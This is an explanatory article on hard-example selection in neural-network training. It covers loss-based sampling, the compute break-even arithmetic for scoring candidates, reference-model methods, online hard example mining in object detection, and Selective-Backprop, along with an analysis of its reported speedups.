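# Hard-example selection in machine-learning training: methods, cost and effect on accuracy

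## Loss, gradient passes and uniform sampling

Hard-example selection is a family of techniques in which a training program measures how badly the current machine-learning model predicts each example in a pool of candidates, then trains the model mostly on the examples with the largest errors. The usual aim is to reduce the cost of training, because a large model can occupy expensive hardware for weeks and already predicts much of its data correctly well before training ends. But finding the remaining hard examples also takes computation, so a method can need fewer training updates and still use more computation in total.

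A hard example is one on which the current model has a high loss (a measure of error) or, for problems the model attempts repeatedly, a low success rate. Hardness depends on the stage of training as well as on the example, so a photograph of a cat may be hard in the first hour and easy in the tenth.

### One training step

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) uses the example of the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, which had about 60 million parameters. The classifier took in an image's pixels and returned a score for each of 1,000 categories. Training is the search for parameter values that make those scores right.

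The program's search relies on the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. If that probability was 99%, the loss on the example is about 0.01; if it was 10%, the loss is about 2.3. Language models use the same formula, with the next piece of text as the right answer.

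Each training step begins with a batch, a small set of examples from the dataset. In the forward pass the program runs the model on the batch and computes every example's loss. In the backward pass it works back through the model's layers to get the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Then it moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the batch's average loss:

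new w = w − α · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b

Here w stands for the parameters, g₁ to g_b for the gradients of the b examples in the batch, and α for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass on general-purpose hardware, according to *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (Jiang, Wong and colleagues, 2019). In a convolutional layer, the standard building block of image models, the forward pass performs one convolution, while the backward pass performs one for the gradient with respect to the layer's input and another for the gradient with respect to its weights. So roughly two thirds of the arithmetic in an ordinary training step comes after the program has computed each example's loss.

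An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2015) describes the common routine as reshuffling the data once per epoch and splitting it into batches, so that each pass uses every example once.

The learning rate usually falls during a run, and an example that Bottou and colleagues adapt from the mathematician Dimitri Bertsekas shows why. Suppose there is a single parameter, and each training example has a bowl-shaped loss whose lowest point lies somewhere between −1 and 1, while the average loss is lowest at 0. If the parameter starts far to the left, every example pushes it to the right, and it hardly matters which one the program draws. Once the parameter is inside the interval, the examples push in different directions. Many single steps now go the wrong way, and progress slows in what Bottou and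 colleagues call a "region of confusion". Learning-rate decay shrinks α on a planned schedule, and the shorter steps let the opposing pushes average out. Decay also complicates comparisons between methods, because a run stopped before its decay has finished will usually look worse than the same method would with a schedule fitted to the shorter budget.

### Why uniform sampling is the default

Uniform sampling means drawing training examples at random with equal probability. Its main justification is a line of algebra. The goal of ordinary training is a low average loss over all n examples in the dataset. If each example has a chance of 1/n of being the next one, the gradient that the program can expect is

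(1/n) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_n)

which is exactly the gradient of that average loss. Any one draw may point in a poor direction, but the draws are right on average, and statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. (The algebra fits independent draws. Shuffling the data and working through it without repeats is slightly different, and Bottou and colleagues note that their analysis covers it only until the first pass ends.)

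Uneven sampling changes the objective that training minimizes. Suppose a dataset has 90 easy examples and 10 hard ones, and the program draws a hard one half of the time. Each hard example then counts nine times as much as each easy one, and the expected gradient is that of a dataset in which half the examples are hard. The designer may want this. If not, the program can multiply each gradient by an importance weight, a factor that scales down the over-sampled examples so that the expected gradient matches that of the original dataset.

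Uniform sampling also takes little computation. It requires no information about the examples, and the computation per step does not grow with the dataset. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with a training set made of ten copies of a smaller one. Computing the full gradient takes ten times as much work per step as it would with a single copy and gives the same direction, while a step on randomly drawn examples takes no more work than before. Real datasets seldom hold exact duplicates, but many contain a lot of near-duplicates, which is part of the reason small random batches replaced full-dataset gradients in large-scale training.

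Random draws don't reduce the redundancy, however. If a tenth of the pictures show nearly the same white van, a tenth of the training effort goes to them until the end of the run, long after the model has learned them. Jiang and colleagues start from the observation that training normally spreads its effort evenly across examples, whether or not the network already predicts them well. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) go further in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, asserting that most of the computation goes to examples that the network handles properly and that training could ignore.

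With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct answer's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that answer. The gradient's size is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.9 at p = 0.1, a ninetyfold difference, yet both backward passes take the same amount of computation. Suppose nine tenths of a dataset sits at p = 0.99 and the other tenth at p = 0.1. Under uniform sampling, the easy examples take 90% of the backward passes but supply only about 9% of the total gradient size. These proportions don't carry over exactly to real networks, which have many layers between the score and the parameters, but Jiang and colleagues found in experiments that low-loss examples tend to have small gradients.

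However, according to the same paper, a model can forget an example that training has skipped for several epochs, and the example's loss then rises again. Some of the computation that seems wasted on examples the model has already learned therefore keeps it from forgetting them.

### What selection could save

The basic procedure adds a selection stage to each training step. The program draws a candidate batch that is larger than it needs and runs a scoring pass on it, which is a forward pass used only to decide which examples to train on. It keeps the high scorers as the training batch and updates the parameters on those. This might help for two separate reasons, which papers do not always distinguish.

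One reason to select examples by loss is to skip backward passes that would teach the model little. The program runs a forward pass on every example to compute its loss, then skips the backward pass for most of the easy ones. The parameters should still change much as they would have without skipping, but with less computation. The savings are limited because every example still needs a forward pass.

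The other is to make more progress per update. The training batch keeps its usual size, but the program fills it with examples chosen from a bigger pool. Each update takes more computation because of the scoring, but the model should need fewer updates. The gain may come from larger gradients or from less noisy ones. Katharopoulos and Fleuret aim for less noisy gradients, choosing examples to reduce the random variation between one batch's gradient and the next. Methods of this sort should be judged on both the step saving (fewer parameter updates to reach a target) and the compute saving (less total computation to reach it, including scoring). A large step saving can come with a compute saving that is zero or negative.

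Faster training does not imply higher final accuracy. A method could reach the usual accuracy in half the time and then stop improving, or take twice as long and end up more accurate. *Active Bias* (Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum, 2017) reweights examples to improve accuracy, and Jiang and colleagues observe that much of the older work had that aim and often made training slower, for instance by adding a second network. Their own opening example instead measures how long a network takes to reach an error of 1.72% on photographs of house numbers, which is 1.2 times the final error of ordinary training. Reaching that error sooner is evidence of speed, but it doesn't show which method would have produced the better final model.

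### Active learning, curricula and boosting

Several older ideas also involve choosing or weighting examples, and their names turn up in the same papers.

In active learning, the program picks which examples from an unlabelled pool a person should label next, to save the annotator's time. It can't compute a loss without a label, so it relies on signs of uncertainty, such as a prediction close to fifty-fifty. Hard-example selection normally has every label from the start and aims to reduce computation instead. Uncertainty scores can also be applied to labelled data, as Chang and colleagues do when they favour examples whose predicted probability keeps changing during training or lies near the decision threshold. Bottou and colleagues use "active learning" more broadly, for any technique in which the current parameters influence which examples come next, a definition that covers all hard-example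 selection.

Curriculum learning presents easy examples first and harder ones later, often following a ranking that a teacher or another model supplied beforehand. Self-paced learning ranks examples by the model's own current loss and prioritizes those with low loss. Hard-example selection uses the same measurement but prioritizes examples with high loss.

Curricula and hard-example selection could both work partly because "hard" has two meanings. Some theoretical work on curricula defines an example's difficulty as its loss under the best possible model, whereas hard-example selection uses its loss under the current model. A blurred or wrongly labelled picture is hard in both senses. A clear picture of an animal that the model has not yet learned to recognise is hard only in the second sense, so there is reason to select it under either approach.

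Boosting trains a succession of models, each on data weighted towards the mistakes of the last, and combines them in a weighted vote. AdaBoost, the best-known version, multiplies the weight of each correctly classified example by ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the current model's weighted error rate, and then rescales the weights. At an error rate of 20% that factor is one quarter, so the weight of misclassified examples relative to the others quadruples for the next model. Hard-example selection trains only one model and shifts the emphasis between examples during a single run.

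### Mining false positives before deep learning

*Repeat Until Bored* (Munro, 1991), an early test of selection by error, computed the error on every pattern in the training set, trained on the worst one, and repeated. The tasks were to decide whether two or three bits contain an odd number of ones, and the error stayed high on all the patterns. Munro then tried repeating each example until its error fell below a threshold before drawing another at random. This made learning much faster or much slower, depending on the task and the threshold. A set of four or eight patterns has no redundancy to exploit, so the first method's failure is weak evidence about large datasets, but it does suggest that training on one high-error example at a time can undo progress on the rest.

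The idea was better suited to object detection. A face detector of the 1990s slid a small window across an image at many positions and sizes and classified each window as a face or a non-face. Pictures of faces were scarce and easy to collect, but almost every window of almost every photograph is a non-face, and nobody could store or train on them all. Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, dealt with this using a loop they called a "boot-strap". They trained a classifier on the faces and a small set of non-faces, ran it on a sequence of images, added the windows it misclassified as faces to the training set as negatives, and trained again. Their database contained 47,316 windows, of which 4,150 were faces.

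Rowley, Baluja and Kanade (1995) used the same loop with a neural network in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*. Their first negatives were 1,000 images of random pixels. In each round they ran the network on scenery without faces and added as many as 250 of its false detections to the negatives. A typical run ended with about 8,000 non-faces out of the 146,212,178 windows available, or roughly one in 18,000.

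Both detectors worked well by the standards of the day, but neither study compared selected negatives with uniformly sampled ones. Sung and Poggio varied the classifier, the distance measure and the model of a face in their experiments, but not the method of choosing negatives. Rowley and colleagues compared their system with Sung and Poggio's, which had also been trained on mined negatives.

Researchers adopted the loop to train detectors for pedestrians and other objects, under the name of hard negative mining. They often used it with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. *Learning detectors quickly using structured covariance matrices* (2014) explains why the two work well together. The final boundary depends only on the support vectors, the examples that lie on or inside the margin or on the wrong side of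 it, so training on these alone would produce the same detector. Mining amounts to guessing that the strongest false positives are support vectors, then checking the guess with another search through the data. Felzenszwalb and colleagues proved that the procedure converges to the best solution for the full dataset, according to the short history in *Representation Learning from Limited Educational Data with Crowdsourced Labels* (2020).

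That guarantee does not extend to deep networks. A support vector machine's loss is exactly zero for an example that lies safely on the correct side, so leaving it out changes nothing. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, and a deep network has no single best solution that the loop must reach. The old detectors searched for new negatives only between rounds of training. Online hard example mining, which Shrivastava and colleagues introduced for neural-network detectors, sampled by current loss during training. Loshchilov and Hutter had by then tried loss-based sampling on image classification. When selection happens at every step, each update changes the losses that the next choice depends on, so the program must either rescore its candidates or use old scores.

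## When scoring examples pays for itself

Rescoring candidates at every step takes extra compute, so it saves compute overall only if it reduces the number of updates enough to offset the scoring. If a forward pass on one example takes 1 unit of compute, the backward pass takes about 2, so uniform sampling takes about 3 units for each example in the training batch.

### The break-even point for an update

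With selection, the program scores ρ candidates for each example it trains on, so keeping one in ten means ρ = 10. If the full model does the scoring, the cost per training example rises from 3 to ρ + 3. Selection then saves computation only if the number of updates, as a share of the number that uniform sampling needs, falls below

3 / (ρ + 3)

That share is 0.6 for ρ = 2 and about 0.23 for ρ = 10. A method that keeps one candidate in ten must therefore reach its target in less than a quarter of the usual updates to save anything.

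This count includes two forward passes for each chosen example, one for scoring and one for training. The program could skip the second by keeping the activations from the first, which are the intermediate values that each layer computes and that the backward pass needs. The compute then drops to ρ + 2, and the break-even share rises to 0.75 for ρ = 2 but only to 0.25 for ρ = 10. In *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) use the lower count for JEST, a method that selects batches of captioned images. In *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop*, Balles, Archambeau and Zappella (2023) ran the second pass because the deep-learning frameworks of the time did not make the reuse practical. They mention that using bigger batches for scoring than for training might compensate, since stored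 activations take up most of the memory in training and a scoring pass can discard them.

The two-to-one ratio between backward and forward passes is a good approximation. Language-model researchers use it in their standard estimate of 2 operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) for a forward pass and 6 for a full training pass. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) uses the same estimate. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing and AI, the ratio is almost always near 2:1 for deep convolutional networks with large batches, but can range from 1:1 to 3:1 for other designs. At ρ = 2, that range would put the break-even share between 0.5 and 0.67.

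Scoring takes less compute per update when the program scores a pool once and trains on the selection for several epochs. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) trained its models for two epochs, so a selector that needs one forward pass per candidate would add only ρ/2 forward passes per selected example per epoch. At ρ = 10, this raises the break-even share from 0.23 to 0.38. But the scores then reflect the model before training and aren't updated as it learns.

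### The ceiling on one pass through the data

The arithmetic looks different when the aim is to skip backward passes on a fixed dataset. Suppose the program scores every example and trains on a fraction f of them. Each example costs 1 unit to score and, on average, 3f units to train on, against 3 units in ordinary training. As a share of ordinary training, one pass through the data therefore costs

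1/3 + f

Balles and colleagues derive the same figure for compute and conclude that the program must drop more than a third of the examples to save anything. Keeping half of them reduces compute to 0.83 of an ordinary pass, and keeping a tenth reduces it to 0.43. Scoring takes a third of an ordinary pass's compute however few examples the program keeps, so this method can never cut the total to a third. Keeping the activations from scoring changes the formula to 1/3 + 2f/3, where f is the fraction of examples kept, but the same limit applies.

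Larger speedups are still possible if the model also needs fewer passes through the data. Jiang and colleagues reported that Selective-Backprop, which skips the backward pass for some examples, reached a target error up to 3.5 times faster than ordinary training on photographs of house numbers. It kept about a quarter of the examples, which by the formula cuts the computation per pass through the data by a factor of about 1.7. The rest of the speedup probably came from needing about half as many passes through the data.

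A pass that uses less compute is worth little if the model learns less from it, and a random subset of the same size needs even less compute. Scoring every example and training on a quarter of them takes as much compute as training on a random 58% without scoring. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* that selection can use less compute than a full run without being the better use of a budget. In their hypothetical example, selection uses 20 units of a 100-unit budget, which leaves 80 for training on the selected data, while random data get nearly 100. Random data can then produce the better model if the last 20 units of training still bring a noticeable improvement, even when selected data are better at equal amounts of training. Selected data can keep their advantage if the learning curve has flattened by then.

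### Adding a reference model

Many methods use a second model to judge candidates, and somebody has to train it. Evans, Pathak and colleagues (2023), in *Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, put all the costs into one condition for a net saving:

(3·F_learn + ρ·F_act)·β + 3·F_ref < 3·F_learn

F_learn is the compute needed for a forward pass through the learner, the model being trained. The right-hand side is thus the compute per example for a uniform update. F_act is the compute needed to score one candidate, and ρ is again the number of candidates per training example. β is the number of updates the learner needs with selection, divided by the number it needs with uniform sampling. It multiplies the whole bracket because every update involves both training and scoring. The last term on the left, 3·F_ref, is the compute needed to train the reference model, assuming it sees as many examples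 as the uniform run does.

F_act depends on the selection rule. If the program scores examples by the reference model's loss alone, F_act equals F_ref. Reducible loss, the current model's loss minus the reference model's, normally requires a forward pass through both models, so F_act is F_learn + F_ref. ClassAct, Evans and colleagues' method for image classification, computes the score with a small "online" model instead of the learner and trains the two alongside each other, which makes F_act 2·F_ref.

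Their figures for vision transformers, a common family of image models, show how much the choice matters. A forward pass takes 61.6 billion operations in the large version (ViT-L), 17.6 billion in the base version (ViT-B) and 1.3 billion in the tiny one (ViT-Ti). With a ViT-L learner and ρ = 2, the condition gives these limits:

| Models that score the candidates | F_act (billions) | β must be below |
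|---|---|---|
| Two ViT-Ti models | 2.6 | 0.95 |
| The learner and a ViT-Ti reference | 62.9 | 0.58 |
| Two ViT-B models | 35.2 | 0.52 |
| The learner and a ViT-L reference | 123.2 | no value works |

The last row fails at any β because training a reference model of the learner's size for the same length of time already takes as much compute as the uniform run. Scoring with two ViT-B models takes less compute than scoring with the learner, but their limit is worse than that of the learner with a tiny reference, because the ViT-B reference takes much more compute to train.

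The printed condition omits the online model's own updates. Including them makes little difference for a ViT-Ti, but with ViT-B scorers it lowers the limit from 0.52 to 0.43. Evans and colleagues seem to have included these updates in their results, at least for the version that trains on captioned images. With a ViT-B in all three roles, the learner needed 51% fewer updates to match uniform training on one benchmark, but the run used 163% more computation. The printed condition would give an increase of only 114%, but adding the online model's updates brings it to the published 163%.

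### Making the scores cheaper

The oldest way to reduce scoring computation is to reuse losses from earlier in the run. Loshchilov and Hutter found that choosing examples from stored losses added about 5% to training time, and they expected about 20% if the program also recomputed every loss once every two epochs. Their estimate is close to the calculated overhead, since recomputing adds half a forward pass per example each epoch, which is a sixth of an ordinary update. Jiang and colleagues found that a version of Selective-Backprop that scores examples only every third epoch reached its targets 26% sooner on average than the version that scores them every epoch. They also tried to predict current losses from past ones, but no predictor did better than using the old values.

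Old scores can be least reliable at the top of the ranking, where examples are selected. In an experiment that Luo and colleagues describe, gradient-based scores that were 40 updates old still ranked the candidates in nearly the same order as fresh scores (rank correlation of at least 0.95), but the top tenth by old score missed 10% to 22% of the examples in the top tenth by fresh score. Old losses are also unavailable when training uses each example only once, as is common for large language models.

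Another option is to select examples during only part of the run. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), selection during the first 2,000 updates and after the 20,000th kept 96% of the improvement from continuous selection, with less than a fifth of the overhead. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* automates this decision by estimating how much larger a uniform batch would have to be to give an equally steady gradient, and turning selection on when that factor is high enough. In the paper's analysis, a factor above (ρ + 3)/3, the reciprocal of the earlier break-even share, guarantees a speedup. While selection is off, the estimate needs no extra forward pass because it uses the passes that training already does.

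A smaller scorer also reduces the number of operations. ClassAct's reported total computation was up to 25% lower than that of uniform training because its scorers were tiny. The scorer's size matters relative to the model that will use the data. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) estimates that choosing fine-tuning data by a language model's loss takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 10⁸ for a simple word-matching method. By that study's estimates, as Luo and colleagues report them, the loss-based method is worth the extra computation only when the trained model is about five times the size of the scorer, and a gradient-based method only when it is about ten times the size. Both estimates extrapolate from smaller models.

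The program can also score with the full-size model but do less computation per example. *Partial Forward Blocking* (2025) decides early, so rejected examples pass through only the shallow layers. Flexi-JEST, a variant of JEST, scores images at low resolution by cutting them into patches of 32 × 32 pixels instead of 16 × 16, which reduces the operations for scoring by 72% and the time by 67%. In the JEST paper, Evans and colleagues state that the overhead per update falls from 133% to 10% at ρ = 5, but only part of that drop comes from low-resolution scoring. Flexi-JEST also trains on half of each batch at low resolution, which reduces the computation for training itself. Without that change, the overhead would be about 47%. A uniform run could train at mixed resolution too, and Flexi-JEST uses about 73% more computation per update than such a run.

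Using lower-precision numbers can also make scoring faster on suitable chips. The loss of precision affects scoring less than training because scoring needs only the loss value. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, estimate that a low-precision forward pass can be about ten times faster than a full training step, compared with about three times for an ordinary forward pass. At ρ = 10, that would raise the break-even share of updates from 0.23 to 0.5 when measured by time. The share measured by operations would stay the same because lower precision doesn't reduce the number of operations.

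Scoring candidates on one set of machines while another trains saves elapsed time but does not reduce the number of operations. Evans and colleagues ran their captioned-image method this way as fast as uniform sampling, even with full-size scorers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else the machines could do. Mindermann and colleagues argue that adding machines eventually stops making large training runs faster, but that scoring divides easily among machines until sending out updated parameters becomes the bottleneck. Jiang and colleagues doubted that scoring on a second, equally powerful processor would beat sharing the training between the two. They preferred the idea of a cheap chip for scoring, and noted that copying a new version of the model to a second device could take up to a minute. Both positions seem right for their scale, since Jiang and colleagues worked with small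 image datasets.

The remaining way to save compute is to reuse a reference model's scores across many runs, which is possible because the reference model doesn't change. Mindermann and colleagues used one small reference model for 40 training runs across five architectures. JEST's scores depend on which other examples are in the batch, so it stores the reference model's summary of each image and caption instead. Without stored results, a full-size reference model would have to process every candidate again, and at ρ = 5 an update would take 4 times as much compute as a uniform one instead of 2.3 times. The current model's losses apply only to its own run, so they can't be reused in this way.

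The number of reuses needed to justify scoring varies a lot. In *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026), a gradient-based selector called LESS used 187 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), of which fewer than 2 went to the final comparison with the target tasks. A newer selector used 58 GPU-hours in total. LESS was more efficient only when the same fixed pool of examples was used for an exceptionally large number of tasks.

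### One run, four speedups

Suppose a dataset has a million images and each training batch has 100. Uniform sampling reaches the target accuracy after 100,000 updates, or 10 epochs. This takes 30 million units of computation, or 30 hours on a machine that does a million units an hour. A selection method with ρ = 5 reaches the same accuracy after 25,000 updates. It trains on 2.5 million examples at 8 units each, including scoring, for a total of 20 million units. If two more machines of the same kind do the scoring, the run takes 10 hours, including some time waiting for updated parameters.

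| Measure | Uniform sampling | Selection | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 100,000 | 25,000 | 4 times |
| Epochs, counting every image scored | 10 | 12.5 | 0.8 times |
| Units of computation | 30 million | 20 million | 1.5 times |
| Elapsed time | 30 hours | 10 hours | 3 times |

The second row would also show a fourfold speedup if an epoch meant a million examples trained on, and papers define epochs differently. Balles and colleagues count forward passes, so scored examples use up the budget whether or not the model trains on them. Someone who rents the machines by the hour saves no money here, because three machines for 10 hours cost as much as one machine for 30 hours.

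*The Efficiency Misnomer*, a 2021 paper on how researchers compare models, warns that two measures of efficiency can rank the same models in opposite orders, and that elapsed time depends heavily on the hardware and the quality of the code. Mindermann and colleagues reported epochs because elapsed time varies in this way. On a million clothing photographs from the web, their method needed 18 times fewer updates than uniform sampling, averaged over several architectures. They reported 2.7 times less computation, including the reference model's training.

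## Training on the highest-loss examples

The most direct way to find hard examples is to rank them by loss. Munro's experiments suggested that always training on the example with the highest loss can undo progress on the others, so practical methods use a wider range of examples. These methods differ mainly in how strongly they favour high losses and how recently those losses must have been computed.

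### Ranking by the last known loss

Loshchilov and Hutter keep a list of the whole training set, sorted by the loss that each example had when the program last processed it. The program fills every batch from this list, and the chance of drawing an example falls exponentially with its rank:

chance of drawing example i ∝ s^(−i/N)

Here i is the example's rank (1 for the highest loss) and N is the size of the dataset. The selection pressure, s, is how many times more likely the highest-loss example is to be drawn than the lowest-loss one. At s = 1, sampling is uniform. At s = 100, the hardest tenth gets 37% of the draws and the easier half gets 9%. At s = 100 million, the hardest tenth gets 84% and the easier half gets about 1 draw in 10,000.

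Loshchilov and Hutter's method selects examples by the rank of their loss rather than its size, so a few examples with enormous losses can't dominate the batch. They deliberately left out importance weights, so the method minimizes a loss that gives hard examples more weight. When they added importance weights, accuracy on held-out data fell in every case they tried.

The method's weakness is that its stored losses become outdated. When the selection pressure s is high, an example that has dropped to the bottom of the list may not be selected again for many epochs, even if its actual loss has since risen. In the experiments, training with s = 100 million was very fast for about ten epochs, but then the loss stopped falling and some runs diverged. Recomputing every loss once every two epochs largely fixed this, though it made little difference at s = 100. Loshchilov and Hutter also tried gradually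 lowering s to 1, so that a run would end with uniform sampling.

Their main test used 50,000 training images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Selection made training about five times faster in elapsed time with both optimizers, Adam and AdaDelta, which adapt the step length for each parameter. The error on held-out images also fell up to five times faster, so the model wasn't just memorizing the training set sooner. Because the default settings might have favored selection, they also ran an automated search of about 1,000 configurations for each method. A threefold speedup is the fairer estimate, since with both methods tuned, 10 minutes of training with selection gave about the same error as 30 minutes without it.

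The results beyond MNIST were weaker. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the method did slightly better than drawing examples independently at random, which misses about 37% of the examples in any one epoch. It did no better than ordinary shuffling, which misses none and is what almost everyone uses. Loshchilov and Hutter called this experiment very preliminary. They also tried rank-based selection on conditional random fields, an older type of model used for tasks such as labelling the words in a sentence. It was competitive with a specialized sampling method on three of four datasets and diverged on the fourth, even though s was only about 3.

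MNIST is probably close to a best case for training on the highest-loss examples, because a small network classifies most of the digits correctly after an epoch or two. After that, most uniformly drawn batches contain little the network hasn't already learned.

### Object detection and extreme imbalance

Object detection has an even larger surplus of easy examples, because nearly all regions of an image are background. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, put the ratio at around 70 background regions per object for detectors that start from a shortlist of promising regions. For detectors that slide a window over the whole image, it can reach 100,000 to one. Under uniform sampling, a batch of 128 regions would contain about two objects at the lower ratio, while only about one batch in 780 would contain any object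 at the higher ratio.

Online hard example mining (OHEM) changes how the program picks regions for training the Fast R-CNN detector. The detector first runs the whole image through a large convolutional network, which produces a feature map, a grid of numbers describing each part of the image. A smaller network then classifies each region from the matching part of the map. Ordinary training takes two images at a time and samples 64 regions from each. With OHEM, the program runs the smaller network on all of the regions, about 2,000 per image, and sorts them by loss. It takes the region with the highest loss, discards any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining regions until it has 64. Only those regions go through the backward pass. Without the overlap rule, nearly identical regions from one confusing patch of an image could fill the batch.

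With VGG16, the larger of the two networks tested, the time per update rose from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds. The candidate ratio is about 31, which would normally make an update take more than eleven times as much compute as one with uniform sampling. The increase was smaller here because the regions of an image share one feature map, which the program has to compute anyway.

Detection researchers measure accuracy by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding the objects and penalizes false alarms. On a standard benchmark, PASCAL VOC 2007, OHEM raised the score from 67.2 to 69.9, and with a larger training set from 70.0 to 74.6. On COCO, a harder benchmark, it raised the score from 19.7 to 22.6. In the 67.2 to 69.9 comparison, both detectors had 80,000 updates, but training with OHEM took about 75% longer. Shrivastava and colleagues did not give the baseline that extra time,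 but they did try training it on 2,048 regions per batch with a retuned learning rate, which raised its score to 68.7, slightly more than half of OHEM's gain.

The baseline, however, was stronger than uniform sampling. Fast R-CNN normally reserves a quarter of each batch for objects and favors background regions that slightly overlap an object, which are assumed to be the confusing ones. Dropping the quota lowered accuracy by about 3 points. OHEM needs neither rule, because if the detector gets worse at recognizing objects, their losses rise until they are selected again.

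Extreme imbalance favours selection partly because it makes so much of the data redundant. A detector that has learned to classify one patch of sky as background can do the same for most others. Imbalance also weakens the usual objection that uneven sampling changes the objective. Few users of a detector care about its average loss over all regions, since a model that called everything background would already have quite a low average loss. OHEM also produced the lowest average loss over all regions of any method in the comparison, so in this case concentrating on hard examples helped with the original objective too.

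In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) addressed the same imbalance by multiplying each region's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This saves no computation, because training still uses all of the regions, about 100,000 per image. At γ = 2, a region that the model already gets right with 90% probability counts for a hundredth of its normal loss. With focal loss, their detector scored 36.0 on COCO, compared with 32.8 for the best OHEM setting they tried, which discarded easy regions instead of shrinking their loss.

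### How Selective-Backprop chooses

Most image classification datasets have no such imbalance and no shared feature map, so each scoring pass costs a full forward pass. Selective-Backprop, the method of Jiang and colleagues, accepts that cost and tries to save on backward passes. Its rule is

chance of selection = (loss percentile)^β

The percentile is the share of recent losses lower than the example's own, from 0 to 1. To estimate it, the program keeps a buffer of the losses of the last R examples it processed. Unlike Loshchilov and Hutter's list, the buffer doesn't grow with the dataset, and the program computes a new loss for every example before deciding whether to train on it.

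A higher exponent β makes the rule more selective. At β = 2, an example harder than 90% of recent ones has an 81% chance of selection, a median example has 25%, and one harder than only 10% has 1%. Because percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected share of examples kept is 1/(β + 1), or a half at β = 1, a third at β = 2 and a quarter at β = 3.

In each epoch, the program shuffles the data and runs forward passes on batches of 128 examples. It randomly decides whether to select each example and adds the selected ones to a waiting batch. Once that batch reaches 128, the program runs a normal training step on it. At β = 2, filling the batch takes about three candidate batches, so an epoch contains about a third of the usual number of updates.

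Keeping the same share of examples throughout the run is a limitation. The program skips two thirds of the examples even in the first epoch, when nearly all of them are hard. Near the end, it still trains on a third of them, even if the model has learned almost all of them well.

Jiang and colleagues compared the gradient of a full batch with the gradient of only its highest-loss examples. Using the top 10% by loss left the sign of more than 80% of the gradient's components unchanged. After the first epoch, the gradients of high-loss subsets were also closer in direction to the full batch's gradient than those of random subsets were. Balles and colleagues instead measured squared distance from the gradient of the whole dataset, and found that the gradients of loss-based subsets were further away than those of random ones. The two findings are compatible because Balles and colleagues used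 untrained networks, whereas Jiang and colleagues saw the advantage only after an epoch of training. Squared distance, unlike direction, also depends on the length of the gradient, which high-loss examples tend to increase.

Stale-SB is a variant that scores examples only every n-th epoch, so an example with a high loss at scoring time has a high chance of selection in each of the n epochs until the next scoring. The selected examples still get a fresh forward pass, because the training step needs one. At n = 3, scoring takes on average a ninth of the computation of an ordinary training pass, instead of a third.

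### Checking the speedups

Jiang and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same number of photographs, but in 100 categories) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For each dataset, they tuned only the share of examples kept. They measured how long each method took to reach 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 times the final error of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training ended at 2.96% error, so the loosest target was about 4.1%.

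The earlier cost formula provides a check on the results. If the program keeps a fraction f of the examples and needs the usual number of passes through the data, training should take 1/3 + f of the usual time. With Stale-SB at n = 3, it should take 1/9 + f.

| Dataset | Share kept | Expected speedup | Reported speedup | Expected, Stale-SB | Reported, Stale-SB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 1.5 | 1.2–1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5–2.0 |
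| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.0–1.6 |
| SVHN | 25% | 1.7 | 3.4–3.5 | 2.8 | 4.3–5.0 |

The basic method's results on CIFAR are close to what using less computation per pass would give on its own. Jiang and colleagues report that, in two of their breakdowns of training time, Selective-Backprop and ordinary training took the same number of epochs to reach the target. So on these datasets the model learned about as much from an epoch with selection as from a full one, with no sign that it learned more.

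The learning-rate schedule may account for part of this. On CIFAR-10 the learning rate dropped fivefold at epochs 60, 120 and 160, and each epoch was one scoring pass, however few examples the program trained on. The error usually falls sharply right after such a drop. A method with faster epochs gets to the drop sooner, so it may reach the target sooner whichever examples it keeps. Training on a random third of the data would get to the drop even sooner, because it needs no scoring. Jiang and colleagues didn't include that baseline. Balles and colleagues later did, and found that loss-based selection didn't consistently beat it. However, Jiang and colleagues saw the same trends with a constant learning rate, so the schedule is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

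The model also needed fewer passes on SVHN, which less computation per pass can't explain. The most likely reason is the makeup of the dataset. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* lists 73,257 images in the standard training set and 531,131 in an "extra" set, which add up to the 604,388 that Jiang and colleagues used. The collectors built the extra set by raising the threshold of their digit detector, which biased the set towards digits that are easy to detect. About 88% of the training images come from this easier set. Uniform sampling uses them for most of its updates, so a batch of high-loss images can teach the model much more. In this respect, SVHN is more like object detection than like CIFAR.

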